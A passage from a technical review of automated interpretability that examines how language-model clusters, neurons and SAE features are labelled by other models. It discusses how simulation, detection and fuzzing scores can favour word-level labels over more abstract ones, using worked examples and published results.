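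They matched clusters between two training stages of one model by comparing how each cluster divides the same tokens, with a lower mismatch score meaning a closer match. One of the best matches in their tables, with a score of 0.00007, pairs "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". Two clusters that are both called "definite article" have a score of 0.0048, well over the limit of 0.0025 for an accepted match. So some of the names or some of the matches are wrong.

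The problem may lie in how the cost is calculated rather than in the names. The cost is an average over all pairs of tokens, and small clusters separate few pairs, so two small clusters can have a low cost without sharing any tokens. By the published formula, two non-overlapping clusters of 50 tokens each in a sample of 100,000 would have a cost of about 0.001 and would pass. Large clusters, which "definite article" probably describes, get a high cost from modest disagreements. Reading the tokens in each cluster would show whether the name or the formula is at fault.

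Given a separate prompt, Mistral classified each cluster as semantic, syntactic or mixed. The prompt did not include the cluster's name, the model or the layer, so a bad name could not affect the category.

| Model | Clusters, all layers | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

Syntactic clusters are the most common type in most of the network, and mixed ones become more common in later layers. These percentages can't be read as shares of surface and abstract clusters, because the prompt's semantic category includes any topic or type of entity. Its syntactic category, which covers punctuation, formatting and word forms, matches surface clusters well enough. But a cluster of month names would probably be labeled semantic, even though a search for twelve words would find its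 members.

Two details of the prompt may also bias the counts. It includes only the first 200 characters of each context, and because the context ends at the member token, a long one loses the words closest to that token, which are often the ones that matter. The prompt also describes the predicted next tokens as auxiliary evidence. Mistral classified no cluster in either model as explained by the predicted tokens alone, and it is hard to know how much of that result comes from the instruction.

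### One token with several functions

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found clusters for which a token list would be useless. They clustered tokens in context by their susceptibility vectors rather than by activations. A token's susceptibility vector has one number for each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each number measures how the model's prediction of the token depends on that head. To compute it, they varied the weights slightly around their trained values and recorded how changes in the head's behaviour went along with changes in the model's error on the token. Two tokens have similar vectors if the model predicts them in similar ways.

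They computed 780,000 such vectors for Pythia-14M, a very small model, and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. They then searched for groups with many links inside and few leading out, and found 510. Some groups split a single token by what it does:

| Token | Function | Cluster numbers |
|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication | 15, 57 |
| * | Emphasis in formatted text | 504 |
| . | Decimal point | 127 |
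| . | End of a statement | 198 |

A namer would get the same list for both kinds of asterisk cluster, with the asterisk as its only item. The name "asterisk" would be accurate for both but would hide the distinction the model makes between them. The sentences containing the asterisks would reveal that distinction at once, as sentences did for the decimal numbers in BERT.

Gordon and colleagues give twelve example patterns, seven of which involve a single token, such as the "(" after a function name. The other five group several words or symbols, including "True" with "False", and "thus" with "therefore". Larger structures, such as HTML markup, appear as networks of linked clusters. Most of these patterns depend on context without being abstract. They describe the cluster with "thus" and "therefore" as "logical implication", which sounds more abstract than the rest, but a search for a few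 words might find every member. The description would be justified if phrases such as "it follows that" led to the same cluster.

About half of the 510 clusters have a matching SAE feature in Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. So clustering and SAEs both find some of these fine distinctions between uses of a token.

### Naming from whole spans

A namer has much more context when the members of a cluster are adjacent in the text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, achieved this by changing what they clustered. They trained a small network to compress a model's activations, from the start of a text up to the current token, into 128 numbers. Training rewards the network when the numbers at one token predict the numbers at the next, which favours information that changes slowly.

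They did this for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it solved maths problems. They used k-means to sort the compressed vectors into 64 clusters, then merged these into 12 broader groups. For each cluster, they collected typical spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens from that cluster. GPT-5.4 read the spans and wrote a short name and a one-sentence description. It named one cluster "known formula retrieval". One of the broader groups covers disambiguation, with spans such as "Wait, we already added 6". If GPT-5.4 had read a list of frequent tokens from that group instead, it might well have written "the word 'wait'".

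The prompt deserves only part of the credit, because the names also depend on how the clusters were found. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied the same clustering to ordinary activations and SAE features, the resulting groups switched at seemingly arbitrary points and mostly reflected individual words. Spans taken from such groups would often be only a token or two long. Even a generous prompt can't show the namer a whole reasoning step if the discovery method has already split that step among many clusters.

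They also tested some names by pushing the model's activations towards a cluster and checking whether the model behaved as the cluster's name predicted. This is a harder test than checking whether a name fits a list of tokens. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally adds them one at a time, but when pushed towards "known formula retrieval", it used the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. Pushing towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity produced the expected behaviour on 30 of 33 prompts.

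Steering towards a cluster can fail because the behaviour wasn't available for that prompt, even if the cluster's name is right. When the model had to add the numbers up to 61, for example, it used the formula no matter which cluster Ustaomeroglu and Qu steered towards. A success supports the general idea in a name more than its exact wording, since the name "shortcut" would have led to the same prediction as "known formula retrieval". They advise readers to treat the labels as useful summaries, not as definitive explanations.

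### When the labels become the data

In all of these studies, the clusters exist before anyone names them. A researcher with a large dictionary of features may instead label the features first and then cluster the labels, because a million labels are too many to read. An embedding model turns each label into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors, and a language model may then name each group from its labels. None of these steps uses the features themselves, so a mistake in a label can put a feature in the wrong group.

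Under its published label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", the "forever" feature from Neuronpedia would probably join features about permanence. Under the label "forever", it might instead join words about time, near "sometimes". Labels can also err in the opposite direction, towards the surface. If a feature tracks changes of plan but its label is "the word 'wait'", it would join a group of word features, and someone looking through the groups about reasoning would miss it.

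Later steps can make the first error worse. The model that names the group receives only labels, so it may summarise several overly abstract labels as "permanence" and make the group look like strong evidence for a general concept. Features that share a label, as many do in McCann's results, also occupy the same point, however different their directions are.

Sharma and colleagues took a smaller step of this kind, reducing 1,724 raw labels for code clusters to 43 standard tags by hand and by frequency. Across three models, the 25 most common tags covered the great majority of clusters, which they interpret as a sign that the models share concepts. But the language model that assigned the tags worked from a fixed dictionary. That alone would make the three models look more alike, because clusters that differ in detail can receive the same tag.

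Ustaomeroglu and Qu had one language model describe the course of a maths solution from its text, and a second describe it from a sequence of labelled units, either their groups or SAE features. Other models then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The groups averaged 5.74 and the SAE features 3.52. For the SAE, the second model saw ten features and their labels for every 50 tokens. If those labels named words but the features tracked steps of reasoning, the labels would lower the SAE's score. The comparison tests the units and their labels together, so the gap could come from either.

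A researcher who groups features by their labels can check the result by regrouping the features by their SAE decoder directions or by the tokens on which they fire. Features that change groups are the ones whose activating text is most worth reading.

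## Simulation scoring and its focus on single tokens

Few of the cluster names described so far were tested on how well they predict anything. Neuron labels have been tested this way since 2023, when OpenAI introduced simulation scoring. In this method, a language model uses a neuron's label to guess how strongly the neuron fires on each token of a text.

### From a label to a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how OpenAI labelled neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using GPT-4 both to write the labels and to test them. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations on a single token for each neuron.

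The prompt put each token of these excerpts on its own line, followed by its activation. For neurons active on fewer than a fifth of tokens, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the prompt listed the tokens with non-zero activations on their own. For the "don't stop" neuron, such a list would contain only "stop", much as the brackets in later prompts mark only that word.

To score the label, GPT-4 read it alongside an excerpt and predicted a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

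score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

where aₜ is the neuron's true activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their means over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A simulator that guesses 5 wherever it should guess 10 loses nothing, because only the pattern of high and low guesses matters.

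OpenAI scored labels on five random excerpts (the "random-only" score) and on five random excerpts plus five that strongly activate the neuron (the "top-and-random" score). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that the second score includes strongly activating excerpts because most neurons fire so rarely that a few random excerpts give a poor sample of their activity.

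OpenAI also used a more demanding score as a check. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift. A label gets 1 if nothing shifts, and 0 if the predictions shift as much as they would with the neuron's average activation. This takes much more compute, and OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. People also tended to prefer the labels that scored well.

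### The "stop" feature in numbers

Suppose a unit fires only on the first "stop" in the sentence "Please don't stop until the bus stop." A simulator predicts the unit's activations from each of three possible labels. For simplicity, each word counts as one token, as does the full stop. The numbers are invented.

| Token | True activation | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after a negation" | "Determination to carry on" |
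|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| don't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| until | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **1.00** | **0.49** |

For the broad label "the word 'stop'", the numerator is 75 and the denominator is about 114.6, so the score is 0.65, well below the accurate label's score.

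But this sentence lowers the broad label's score unusually far, because it contains both kinds of "stop". A real top-and-random test has ten excerpts, or 640 tokens. Suppose each of the five strongest excerpts contains "don't stop" once, and the random excerpts don't contain "stop" at all. The broad label then scores 1.00, the same as the accurate one. If the text also contains one "bus stop", the broad label still scores 0.91. Its score falls below 0.8, the threshold OpenAI used to pick out well-explained neurons, only when there are three.

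Gao and colleagues report that this happened with the real "don't stop" neuron, where a label covering every "stop" got a high score. They write that the score depends disproportionately on recall. This imbalance comes from the excerpts, not the formula. If a unit is either on or off, and rarely on, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so false alarms and misses lower it about equally. But half of the excerpts are chosen because the neuron fires strongly in them, so a label that misses those activations will lose points. A false alarm lowers the score only if the text happens to contain a counterexample.

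*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, calculates how rarely that happens. If a share p of all excerpts contains a counterexample, the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. So if one excerpt in a thousand contains "stop" without a negation before it, the five random excerpts would include a counterexample to the broad label about 0.5% of the time.

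### Finding the right token

A label that names a word also specifies exactly which tokens the simulator should predict high activations for, which an abstract label often doesn't do, even when it is correct.

Suppose a neuron tracks plan revision and fires on one token in each passage where a plan is revised. In Wang and colleagues' sentence about backtracking, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", a simulator given the label "revising a plan after an obstacle" could reasonably predict the same activation for every token in "let's return and try another". The label then scores 0.33 on this sentence if the neuron fires on "return", but −0.33 if it fires on the semicolon, where the change of plan begins.

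A longer test helps somewhat, because the simulator also gets credit for the tokens it correctly leaves at zero. With five such passages among ten excerpts, the score rises to 0.44 if the neuron fires within the marked phrases, and to just below zero if it fires outside them. In general, if a simulator spreads its guess evenly over m tokens and only one of them is active, it can score at most about 1/√m.

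Now suppose that only one of the five passages contains the word "return". The label "the word 'return'" doesn't fit the other four, yet it would score 0.45, slightly more than the correct label. The penalty on the abstract label disappears if the neuron stays active across the whole phrase. Simulation therefore disadvantages abstract labels more when the unit's activity is concentrated on fewer tokens.

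*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes simulation and other tests in a common framework, treating the simulator's predictions as stand-in labels for whether a concept is present in an input. In OpenAI's version, each input is a token in its context. These labels are clear for a concept like the word "stop", but there is no clear answer to whether backtracking is present at the word "and".

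The advantage probably doesn't extend to every surface label, and seems to apply mainly to those that name whole words. A language model receives tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write test material for labels, most of its mistakes involved properties such as spelling, and they wrote programs to check those labels instead. A simulator could have the same trouble with a label like "words that contain 'gu'".

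OpenAI's description of its results fits this. It found over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored at least 0.8 and called most of them "not very interesting", while many neurons that looked interesting had poor labels. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 was a weak explainer and failed to notice what the interesting neurons respond to.

### The lookup table and the scores by layer

Most labels scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of about 0.15, and scores fell towards the later layers. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for layer 10 of 48 on the more generous top-and-random test.

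OpenAI compared its labels with a lookup table. The table stores the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary and predicts that average wherever the token appears, so it gives the same number for "stop" in "don't stop" and in "bus stop". A second comparison used labels that GPT-4 wrote from the tokens with the highest averages, without seeing the passages.

The table measures how lexical a neuron is without relying on an explainer or a simulator. A neuron that responds to a fixed set of tokens, whatever surrounds them, will get a table score close to 1. If its label scores much lower, the label has left out some of the tokens or the simulator has applied it incorrectly. A label that scores higher than the table must have captured something about context.

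According to OpenAI's credits, Dan Mossing found many non-trivial neurons, including neurons for similes, by comparing neurons to token baselines. A token lookup table would do poorly on similes because "like" and "as" mostly appear outside them. Steven Bills found other context-sensitive neurons, including one for breaks in a pattern.

The decline with depth has two possible explanations. Early neurons may respond mainly to the current token, because the model has had little chance to mix in context, so short labels describe them well. EleutherAI's scrambling check supports this, since many features in the early layers of GPT-2 were context-independent. Alternatively, the method may work only on lexical neurons, whatever their layer. Later neurons would then score badly because the explainer gets lists of tokens and the simulator has to name the right one, even if a person could describe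 those neurons accurately.

Both readings predict falling scores, and both could be true. If the table's score also fell with depth, that would show that later neurons depend less on the token itself. It wouldn't show why their labels fail, because both the table and the label would do badly on a neuron with several unrelated meanings. Testing the second reading would require neurons that the table predicts badly but that people have described accurately, to see whether simulation gives those descriptions a high score.

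*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) provides another comparison with a lookup table. Its method starts from passages that strongly activate a neuron. It cuts each passage down to the shortest piece that keeps at least half the activation, then replaces the earlier tokens one at a time to find which matter. It also tries substitutes for those tokens suggested by another language model. The result is a graph of exact tokens, with gaps where any token can appear. For one neuron in layer 1, the graph contains "except", but only after a word such as "everyone".

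Across a six-layer model, these graphs predicted activations better than a lookup table did. Context therefore matters for at least some neurons that fire on particular words, even in an early layer. This doesn't show that the neurons are abstract, because the graphs contain only tokens, and a graph could describe the "stop" feature perfectly. The test also used only each neuron's 20 most activating passages, half to build the graph and half to check it, and the model was designed to have neurons that are easier to interpret.

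Scores may also be low because neurons are poor units to explain. OpenAI tried to find directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain better. Starting from a random direction, it had GPT-4 write a label and simulate the activations, then adjusted the direction to raise the correlation, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A search that raises the score will also favour whatever the score favours, so it may tend to find directions that can be described well by naming a word.

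### Testing the highest-scoring labels

To look for false alarms and misses, Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8.

For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If these did not activate the neuron, they counted as false positives. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for strings that did activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. Those it did not cover counted as misses.

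Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on about 36% of the text that fit their labels. Recall averaged 0.50, meaning that about half of the text that activated them did not fit the labels. F1, the usual combined measure, was 0.56, and labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The labels are clearly informative, but far less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.8.

Some of the false alarms show what the labels left out:

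| Label | The neuron fired on | It did not fire on |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" |
| Years, specifically four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| Technology-related words, specifically Linux and robots | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" |

The label for "most" names the right word, but the neuron seems to distinguish "most" as a quantity from "most" in a superlative. One sentence of each kind can't establish this, but the error would be the same sort as calling the "don't stop" neuron "the word 'stop'". The labels for days and technology have a different fault, because each names a whole category when the neuron responds to only part of it.

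A recall of 0.50 is compatible with a score that supposedly favours recall, because the two tests count activity differently. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while correlation gives strong activations much more weight. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on "grow" and at strength 2 on "expand", and a test contains five of each among 640 tokens. A label that mentions only "grow" misses half of the activating tokens but still has a correlation of 0.98. A label can therefore score well in simulation by covering only a neuron's strongest activations, which may all fall on one word.

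All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with those scores. This suggests that among labels that pass the threshold, a higher score doesn't indicate a more accurate label. It doesn't show that the score is useless across all neurons, because the scores in this sample varied so little.

The wording of the labels adds to the difficulty. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and many name a general category, then "specifically" and a narrower one. Huang and colleagues point out that such a label leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on the rest of the category. A simulator can guess high activations on the specific word and low ones elsewhere, in which case a wrong general category would barely lower the label's score.

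### Whether the labelled neurons matter to the model

A neuron can fire on a concept without the model using that neuron to process the concept. To test whether the model uses a neuron, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They ran the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, then copied a neuron's activation from that run into the 2023 run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

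They did this for labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which make up about 27% of all labels. For each task they ranked neurons in three ways: by the simulation scores of the relevant labels, by how closely the neurons' activity followed the relevant tokens in the test text, and at random. They then swapped growing shares of the neurons, starting from the top of each ranking.

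On most tasks, the ranking by simulation score did about as well as the random one. It did better for numbers, but still far worse than the ranking by tokens. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the tokens most closely accounted for 80% of the total effect.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so some of the failure must come from treating neurons as separate units, and even a perfect label might not have helped. The tasks also concern numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, for which literal words are a good guide, so they provide little evidence about labels for abstract concepts beyond the score's failure to identify the important neurons even where words should have been enough.

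### What newer simulators have changed

OpenAI's figures reflect the models of early 2023, and some of the weaknesses they reveal are GPT-4's weaknesses as a simulator. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that GPT-4's published predictions reached a pooled correlation of 0.160, lower than the 0.227 reached by a rule that uses only the order of the excerpts. A newer scorer reached 0.331 on 49 features, but only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among those features. The drop shows that this scorer's accuracy comes from the labels, but not whether it reads abstract labels as well as lexical ones.

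Researchers have also fine-tuned models to write labels and to simulate a unit's activity from them. Some have generated several labels for each unit and kept the one that best predicts its activity. These methods should remove some obvious mistakes, but they pass any bias in the score on to the published labels.

OpenAI tried to improve labels with a method that targets overly broad ones. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, OpenAI ran them through the model, and GPT-4 revised the label based on the results, which raised scores. For the "stop" neuron, one sentence about a bus stop could be enough to correct the label. But the ordinary score would hardly rise unless the excerpts used for scoring included a similar sentence.

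Newer pipelines have kept the scale and the correlation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Google's Gemini Flash to predict activations from 0 to 10. The paper describes these as token-level predictions, but Gemini is prompted to predict how strongly the feature would activate "on each text". If those texts are whole passages, the simulator no longer has to find the active token, and an abstract label can get full credit for identifying the right passages. Small differences in prompt wording could therefore change which labels score highest.

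Predicting every token is also expensive. EleutherAI needed about 24,000 prompt tokens to simulate one feature on five examples, and Gao and colleagues consider measuring precision this way with GPT-4 too expensive. EleutherAI instead developed tests in which the model gives one answer per passage, and the results correlated with simulation scores at 0.61.

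## Detection and fuzzing scores

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token, while in detection and fuzzing it gives one yes-or-no answer per passage. Paulo and colleagues justify the change by arguing that SAE features fire so rarely that knowing when one fires explains most of its variation, even without knowing how strongly. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that should accept the passages that activate the feature and reject the others.

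Both tests are also much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B and 100 passages per feature costs about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 to $18,700, depending on the version. As Chen notes, SAE papers and benchmarks now use these scores to compare dictionaries and explainers, so any bias towards surface labels would affect a lot of research.

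### The two tasks

For detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages in random order, with no tokens marked. It returns 1 for each passage it classifies as having the property in the label, and 0 for the others. For fuzzing, each passage has marks around some tokens, and the scorer returns 1 if the label fits those tokens. The prompt includes an instruction to accept a passage only if every marked token represents the feature.

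Detection therefore tests whether a label picks out the right passages, and fuzzing tests whether it picks out the right tokens. EleutherAI reported both as balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ (true positive rate + true negative rate)

The true positive rate is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. Fuzzing uses correctly and incorrectly marked passages instead. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, so a scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5 whatever the mix of passages. EleutherAI's first detection tests had 50 activating passages and 20 others, so the same scorer would have had an ordinary accuracy of 0.71. Paulo and colleagues use 100 of each, which makes balanced and ordinary accuracy equal.

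To make wrongly marked passages, EleutherAI took text that activates the feature and marked random inactive tokens in it. Its scorer rejected almost none of these passages, which EleutherAI found worrying because random marks should be easy to spot. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the model. Labels that name a theme may have contributed, since the passage still has the theme wherever the marks fall, and a lenient scorer might accept it. The scorer would have no such reason to accept the passage if the label named a word. Paulo and colleagues later scored labels against passages that don't activate the feature at all.

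The prompts are also inconsistent about a common kind of label, one that names a general category and then a specific case. Their example is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." In the sample answers for detection, a passage about a tackle and a guard counts as a match, but one about a defensive end does not, though that is also a football position. In the sample answers for fuzzing, a passage counts as correct when "end" in "Defensive end" is one of the marked words. A scorer that learns from these examples could reasonably treat the general category as part of the label or ignore it.

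Yes-or-no answers also discard activation strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measured this loss with 80 artificial features whose correct labels were known. Each feature had a correct label and a rival label that identified the same active scenes but reversed which was stronger. With partial credit for ties, a score based on strength beat yes-or-no detection by 42 percentage points and an adaptation of fuzzing by 76. If a feature fires strongly on a concept and weakly on stray uses of a related word, a yes-or-no test gives both kinds of activation the same weight.

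### Random and hard negatives

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The test has 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't, and the scorer applies every label perfectly. If the non-activating passages are random text, perhaps one contains "stop", as in "the bus stop". If they are hard negatives, all 100 contain "stop" without a negation.

| Label | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
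|---|---|---|
| "The word 'stop'" | ½ (1.00 + 0.99) = 0.995 | ½ (1.00 + 0.00) = 0.500 |
| "'Stop' after a negation" | ½ (1.00 + 1.00) = 1.000 | ½ (1.00 + 1.00) = 1.000 |

The same labels nearly tie on random text, but on hard negatives the broad label does no better than guessing. In general, if a label accepts every activating passage and a share q of the non-activating passages contain the word it names, its balanced accuracy is 1 − q/2.

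One "bus stop" in 100 passages may be an overestimate. If one passage in a thousand contains "stop" without a negation, 100 random passages will include no such passage about 90% of the time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline, uses ten random negatives per feature. At that rate, ten passages would include no such passage about 99% of the time.

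Fuzzing with random marks doesn't solve the problem. In correctly marked passages, the marks are around "stop" after a negation, and both labels fit. In wrongly marked passages, the marks are around arbitrary tokens, which are rarely "stop" without a negation, and neither label fits, so both labels would score close to 1.

A label can score 0.995 and still predict a feature's activations poorly on ordinary text. Suppose the feature fires in one passage per thousand, and 1% of the others contain "stop". Out of 1,000 passages, the broad label matches about eleven, and only one of them activates the feature, so the label's precision is about 9% and its F1 is about 0.17.

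*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports a general test for this weakness. The researchers took the set of inputs that fit a unit's correct concept, added an equal number of random inputs, and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. If a share p of inputs fits the concept, a perfect label's balanced accuracy falls from 1 to

1 − p / (2(1 − p))

When p is one in a thousand, balanced accuracy drops by 0.0005, which is too small to count, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Across real units in vision and language models, balanced accuracy fell by enough to count in 54% of cases, and F1 did in 99.8%. The opposite test removes half of the correct inputs. A perfect label's balanced accuracy then falls to 0.75, and on real units the drop was large enough to count in 98.7% of cases. Balanced accuracy therefore falls clearly when a label misses activations but barely falls when a label is too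 broad for a rare feature. The paper counts labels that ignore context as too broad, such as "bird" for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

Reporting F1 instead wouldn't help in a test with 100 activating and 100 random passages, because the broad "stop" label has one false alarm there and its F1 is also 0.995. F1 reveals the problem only if activating passages are as rare in the test as in ordinary text, or if the researcher corrects for the difference. The choice of metric matters less when the rival labels are further from the truth. On units with known concepts, the paper measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, F1 0.81, and correlation 0.88.

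Most features are active in less than 0.1% of Paulo and colleagues' text, and they write that random negative passages can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in some contexts. Tests on newly written text suggest the problem is common. EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 labels, and the sentences didn't activate the feature for a significant fraction of the labels. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor sentences.

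*SAEExplainer* describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles but had the overly abstract label "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label failed to activate the feature. Fuzzing would probably give the label a high score, because "Hates" is such a verb and most randomly marked tokens are not. Detection would give it a lower score, because third-person singular verbs are common in random text.

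Reporting scores on random and hard negatives separately can show how much a label's score depends on easy comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with up to 50 passages of each kind, and takes its hard negatives from text where a similar feature fires. The paper also has two language models take turns as explainer and scorer, which helps show whether a result depends on one scorer.

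### Labels that ignore context

Detection penalises some surface labels. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label naming the right tokens but not their context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection, especially if the tokens are common. If so, a low detection score is useful evidence that the label is incomplete, and researchers should look at both scores.

Their example is a feature with a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Its label describes verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The feature fires on "is needed" in "This is needed because Magento" and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, these words are marked, and the scorer correctly accepts them. In detection, it rejects both passages. It also accepts two passages that don't activate the feature, including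 one that says preventing larger issues "is better in the long run".

Paulo and colleagues conclude that the label is too vague about context. "Is" follows "this" in both of the activating passages they print and in neither of the false alarms, so the label "'is' after 'this'" would sort all four correctly. Four passages can't establish what the feature tracks, but they show that a label with a low detection score doesn't necessarily need to be more abstract. The context it lacks may itself be a matter of wording, such as which word comes before.

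This defence of detection is limited, because random negatives expose labels that ignore context when the named word is common but mostly fail to when it is rare. By the formula 1 − q/2, if half of the random passages contain "is", the label "the word 'is'" can score at most 0.75, and a researcher would probably notice. The label "the word 'stop'" makes the same kind of mistake but still scores 0.995, because few random passages contain "stop". Distinctive content words are often rare, and they are also the words people would search for in a list of labels.

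McCann studied labels that include a more common surface pattern, "plural nouns", which people had given to 101 features in two models. They noted that some of these features are active in algebra or in scientific text, but the label omits this. McCann argues that a detection score of 0.95 for such a label would not show that it fits one of these features better than the other 100. This is correct, but the label is unlikely to score that high on random text for a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra. Most English passages contain a plural noun, so a careful scorer would accept most of the negatives too. McCann's argument applies better to fuzzing, where the marks in activating passages would fall on plural nouns and random marks usually wouldn't.

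### When the scorer can't apply a correct label

So far, we have assumed that the scorer in the invented example makes no mistakes. This is reasonable for the label "the word 'stop'", but less so for labels that require judgement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature fires when a writer gives up one plan for another. The label "revising a plan after an obstacle" is correct, but a short passage may show the new plan without the obstacle, so the scorer accepts only 60% of the activating passages. It rejects 95% of the others. The label "the word 'wait'" is wrong but scores higher, because 70% of the activating passages contain the word and 97% of the others don't.

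| Label | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a plan after an obstacle (correct) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| The word "wait" (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.835 |

The wrong label scores higher because the score depends both on whether the label is true of the feature and on whether this scorer can tell from these passages that the label applies. A stronger scorer that accepts 75% of the activating passages would raise the correct label's score to 0.85 and reverse the ranking. Harder negatives could also reverse it. If half of the negatives used "wait" in an unrelated way, as in "please wait by the entrance", the wrong label's score would fall to about 0.59. The correct label would keep its score if those passages didn't confuse the scorer.

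Paulo and colleagues' results confirm that the scorer matters. They gave the same labels to three scorers and report these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The larger Llama raised every score without any change to the labels. Claude improved only on simulation, the hardest of the three tasks. These medians don't show whether abstract labels gained more than surface ones, as the invented example suggests they would. Testing that would require sorting the labels by type and comparing the gains. Newer models may apply abstract labels much more reliably, but they would still have only the passage to judge from.

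Abstract labels don't always score poorly. The label about food and leftovers scored 0.89 on both tests. A few words about food are usually enough to identify the topic. But a retraction, a broken promise or a change of plan depends on how two parts of a text relate, and a 32-token passage may contain only one of them. The disadvantage therefore probably falls mainly on concepts that need more text than the scorer is given, rather than on abstract topics in general.

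### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 labels for features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. They report these rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the labels.

| Pair of scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing and simulation | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing and detection | 0.73 |
| Detection and embedding | 0.71 |
| Detection and simulation | 0.44 |
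| Embedding and simulation | 0.28 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores agree fairly well because both depend on individual tokens, and detection and embedding scores agree because both treat the passage as a whole. Detection and simulation agree much less, so choosing labels by one score would often produce different choices than using the other. Part of this disagreement comes from weak simulators. On a smaller set of 100 features, the correlation between detection and simulation rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude replaced Llama as the simulator.

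How closely detection and fuzzing scores agree also depends on how researchers obtain the labels. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, the two scores were uncorrelated for labels written from random samples of the activations.

One feature's label, which describes web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The label seems to identify the right kind of text, but in simulation the scorer had to guess which parts of an address activate the feature, whereas in fuzzing it only had to recognise that the marked text was an address. A correct label that doesn't name a particular token can therefore score very well when the scorer doesn't have to find that token.

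Another feature's label, about words that connect clauses or indicate direction, movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. In one passage, the feature fires on part of "to close down", but the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and a different "to". Paulo and colleagues say that the embedding model correctly identified that most of the activating sentences mention motion. The label captures a theme of the passages but is nearly useless for predicting which tokens activate the feature. Neither score can settle whether the feature tracks motion or something narrower that often occurs near it, and the quality of the label depends on which it is.

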